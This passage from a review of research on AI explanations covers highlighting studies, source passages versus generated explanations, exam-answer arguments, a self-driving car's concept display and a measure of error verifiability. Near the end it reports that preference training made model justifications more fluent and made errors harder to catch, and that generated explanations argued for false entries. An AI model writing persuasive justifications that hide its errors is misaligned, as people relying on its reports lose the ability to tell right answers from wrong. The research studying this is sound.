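| Highlighting correct | People | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would get 50% of the predictions right. The drop in people's accuracy when the highlighting went from 100% to 85% correct could be chance, but the drop from 85% to 70% was significant. With fully correct highlighting, some people predicted very well while others did little better than guessing. When the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 of the 20 predictions right.

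Some people predicted well without being able to name the pattern, and others named it but predicted less well. Of the 17 people who named it at 85%, only 8 got at least 16 predictions right.

Baer and colleagues did not test error detection directly, since they did not ask anyone whether the highlighting was wrong. But people's ratings suggest that many would have missed the problem. When the highlighting was fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When it was 70% correct, 40% still agreed, although feedback during practice had shown people how often they were wrong. Ratings correlated moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the highlighting was fully correct, and were mostly unrelated to it otherwise.

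The charts were abstract so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, but people can rely on it when they look at photographs. Baer and colleagues describe a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which people often classified images well even when the highlighting was in the wrong place, probably because they recognised what was in the picture. However, prior knowledge doesn't always protect people from incorrect explanations. In a study by Morrison and colleagues, people identified birds with an AI's help, and incorrect explanations made them less accurate, especially if they were not experts. Spitzer and colleagues found similar harm when people classified architectural styles, and the harm continued when they later did the task alone.

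### Source passages and generated explanations

People can check some answers against a document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people tables of facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, and each person had to mark every entry as correct or incorrect. About 30% of the entries each person saw were wrong. For example, one article reported that feeding predators had cut nest losses from 53% to 22%, and a false entry for that article listed a 70% fall in predator sightings.

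One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that a search program matched most closely to the entry. The third saw an explanation written by a language model.

| What people could consult | Time per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Right entries accepted | Wrong entries caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
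| Generated explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 41% |

The last two columns are calculated from the study's average accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the entries were wrong. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, yet people with generated explanations missed more than half of the errors. Most entries were right, so people could accept nearly all of them and still score well.

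People who saw the explanations trusted them no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. But they had more trust in the AI that had filled in the table, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups. They were less accurate mainly on entries that were lists or summaries. For short facts, such as where a study took place, the three groups were about equally accurate.

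The experiment's design put the generated explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers asked the language model to justify every entry, including the false ones, although it sometimes objected. But participants read that a different AI would check each entry and explain why it thought the entry was right or wrong, so they had reason to expect an independent check when they usually got an argument for the entry. A model asked to look for mistakes might have helped them more.

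Other research suggests that people want to see the source. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to rely on an AI's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. They could click to open two source documents for each verdict. People named these documents as the most useful information, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and with or without an explanation.

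But they used the documents less when they had an explanation, and people who trusted the AI more tended to rely more on its explanations. Convenience may matter too. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the sources were links to other websites, and people clicked on at least one only 22% to 28% of the time.

### Arguments for and against an answer

People often have no document to consult. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied this situation using problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The 125 participants had finished high school, so they knew some science but could rarely solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

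There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answer. The other four groups each also saw either the text the model had generated while working on the problem, a summary of that text, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
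| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the last column false trust. In their figures, it was highest among people who saw only the answer, which contradicts their conclusion that reasoning text and one-sided arguments increased it. With one-sided arguments, false trust fell even though people accepted more wrong answers, because they also accepted more right ones.

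People did best with two-sided arguments, accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with no explanation. But the drop in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, could easily be chance. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of at least 14 percentage points.

People said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning text, even though a different model had written the argument after the answer already existed. Feeling informed was again a poor sign that people could tell right answers from wrong ones. When they found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly.

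### Concepts on a car's display

An explanation can reveal a fault if people can compare it with what they see. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional developed CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), which adds named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", to the neural network that plans a car's path. CW-Net learned these concepts from 130 million labelled driving scenes, according to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The last part of the planner must use the concepts to decide what the car should do, and a display shows them to the driver.

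In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) describes a test in which the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle, and anyone in the car could see that there wasn't one.

In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist, which looked like good driving. But the display showed that the planner was not using the cyclist in its decision. The car had stopped only because a separate safety system applied the brakes. The driver could not have found this fault just by seeing the car stop, and then became more careful around cyclists.

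These are individual cases, and Tomov, who works for Motional, says the team used an older experimental planner with known gaps. The display would reveal fewer faults in a better planner. In larger online studies with real driving scenes from Las Vegas, CW-Net's explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do, according to MIT AeroAstro. Those studies tested forward simulation, so the direct evidence of error detection comes from the track. The concept scores also limit how informative the display is, and they can carry information their names don't mention (leakage).

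People had chosen and labelled CW-Net's concepts beforehand, so its results don't show whether people can spot errors in concepts that a program discovers. The apartment, chart, article and exam experiments concern explanations in general. The Atlas study came a little closer to testing this, since raters gave lower scores to names borrowed from other concepts than to the names Atlas had assigned. But the raters judged several names for the same list of words, whereas someone using a library of concepts normally sees one name, with no others to compare it to.

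### Whether an explanation has to make the answer checkable

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations often disappoint because they don't let people verify the AI's answer. In their view, an explanation helps someone taking an AI's advice only to the extent that it makes this possible, and describing the AI's reasoning is not enough. For example, "391 is not prime because it is 17 × 23" lets a reader confirm the answer with one multiplication, without knowing how the AI found it.

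Fok and Weld think that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation, which limits how much any explanation can help. For example, a clerk reviewing a loan application can check that the applicant has missed a payment, but can't confirm from the file that the applicant will default.

A person and an AI achieve complementary performance when they do better together than either would alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues point out that earlier studies found that explanations helped only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the best team. In that situation, people can improve just by agreeing with the AI more often. Bansal and colleagues therefore tested an AI about as accurate as the participants. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations led participants to agree with the AI more often, whether it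 was right or wrong.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, put the decision first and value an explanation by how much it improves that decision. Suppose u(a, s) is the score for taking action a when the true state of the world is s. The best average score for someone who sees information V is

R(V) = E[maxₐ E(u(a, s) | V)]

The person chooses the action with the highest expected score given what they see, and R(V) is the average of that score over everything they might see.

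A lender could score 1 for accepting an applicant who would repay or refusing one who would default, and 0 otherwise. Half of the eight applicants defaulted, so the best average score without any information is 0.5. Knowing only who has missed a payment raises it to 0.875. Knowing all four attributes raises it to 1, because no two applicants have the same record. The full record therefore adds 0.5 to the score, and an explanation that mentions only missed payments provides 0.375 of that gain by itself. With so few applicants, the perfect score would not hold for new ones, and Guo and colleagues group similar cases together to avoid this overfitting.

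They then prove that an explanation computed from the case and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Such a lender would have noticed the missed payment and given it the right weight. If an explanation helps, it must be because real people do not make full use of what is in front of them. This leads to three measurements:

- The most that anyone could gain from the information about each case. For the lender, this is 0.5.
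- How much of that gain people miss when they decide without the explanation. A clerk who predicts default for everyone with high debt is right about six of the eight applicants, which leaves 0.25 to gain.
- How much people actually gain when they receive the explanation, which takes an experiment to find out.

In one medical example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. Ideal use of the patient data would improve the average score by about 0.12, a quarter of what the doctor could achieve without the data, so there was room for explanations to help. Showing the doctor a similar patient provided more information by itself than highlighting the inputs that had influenced the prediction, but both provided far less than the full data.

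The two positions disagree about how an explanation can help. In Guo and colleagues' view, an explanation can be useful if it draws attention to a neglected fact, even if the person still can't confirm the answer. For example, the note about the unusual apartment contained only information people could already see and didn't establish the right price, but it helped people who saw the formula to correct the prediction.

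Fok and Weld could reply that the note helped people verify the price for themselves. But if "verify" includes anything that makes a person doubt a prediction, it is hard to imagine a result that would contradict the theory. The theory is more useful if "verify" means establishing whether the answer is right. It then explains the news article results well, because the paragraphs let people compare an entry with the source, and people caught about twice as many errors with them as with generated explanations. The apartment result shows that "only" is too strong, since the note helped people without letting them establish whether the price was right.

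The framework of Guo and colleagues is compatible with both results, but partly because it does not include a prediction about which explanations people will use well. Researchers can use it to find out whether an explanation failed because there was little to gain from it or because people did not gain what they could. The narrower theory is more directly useful for designing an explanation, because it implies that the explanation should include something the reader can check.

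### Measuring error verifiability

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for language models called error verifiability, which is how well a model's justification lets a reader judge whether its answer is correct. The reader may be a person or another language model. The measure uses two judgements of each answer, one made without the justification and one made with it.

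These judgements divide the answers into four groups, depending on whether the answer was right and whether the first judgement was correct. The score is the average share of correct second judgements across the groups:

v_bal = ¼(v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Here v₁ is the score for right answers that readers first accepted, v₂ for right answers they first rejected, v₃ for wrong answers they first accepted and v₄ for wrong answers they first rejected. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts everything will be 90% accurate, but on this measure will score 1 for both groups of right answers and 0 for both groups of wrong ones, which gives 0.5. A reader who ignores the justification and repeats every first judgement also scores 0.5.

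Giving right and wrong entries equal weight also changes the results of the news article experiment. The average of the share of right entries accepted and the share of wrong entries caught is about 82% for both the full article and the three paragraphs, and 69% for the generated explanations.

Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition mathematics problems, with and without a justification. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. They could work on the problems themselves, so the justifications added little. Agreement between the students and language models was moderate (a kappa of about 0.5), and the researchers used language models as judges for the rest of the study.

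More accurate models did not give justifications that made their errors easier to catch. In one family of models, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant raised accuracy on school arithmetic by up to 56 percentage points but barely changed v_bal. After the stage of this training that teaches a model to produce the kind of answers people prefer, judges caught 60.2% of the wrong answers they had at first accepted, down from 71.7% before that stage. The researchers suspect that the more fluent writing removed clues to the errors. In a comparison of seven models, the most accurate tended to have some of the lowest scores.

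The judging model could reason before responding when it saw only the answer, but had to respond immediately once it saw the justification. Some of the changes between the two judgements may therefore come from this difference in procedure rather than from the justification.

Rewriting justifications in a different style did not raise the scores, and neither did adding wording that matched the model's confidence. Two other methods did:

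- Reflect-and-rephrase, for mathematics, compares a solution with other solutions to the same problem and rewrites the justification to bring out inconsistencies.
- Oracle-rephrase, for factual questions, rewrites the justification using the results of an outside fact-check.

Both methods add information missing from the original justification. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, since the reader gets something to check the answer against. It is also compatible with Guo and colleagues' proof, which covers only explanations computed from the case and the prediction. Similarly, a bank statement showing the applicant's income could help a loan clerk more than a better-written reason for the refusal. However, the judges in these tests were language models, and a clerk would still have to read the statement.
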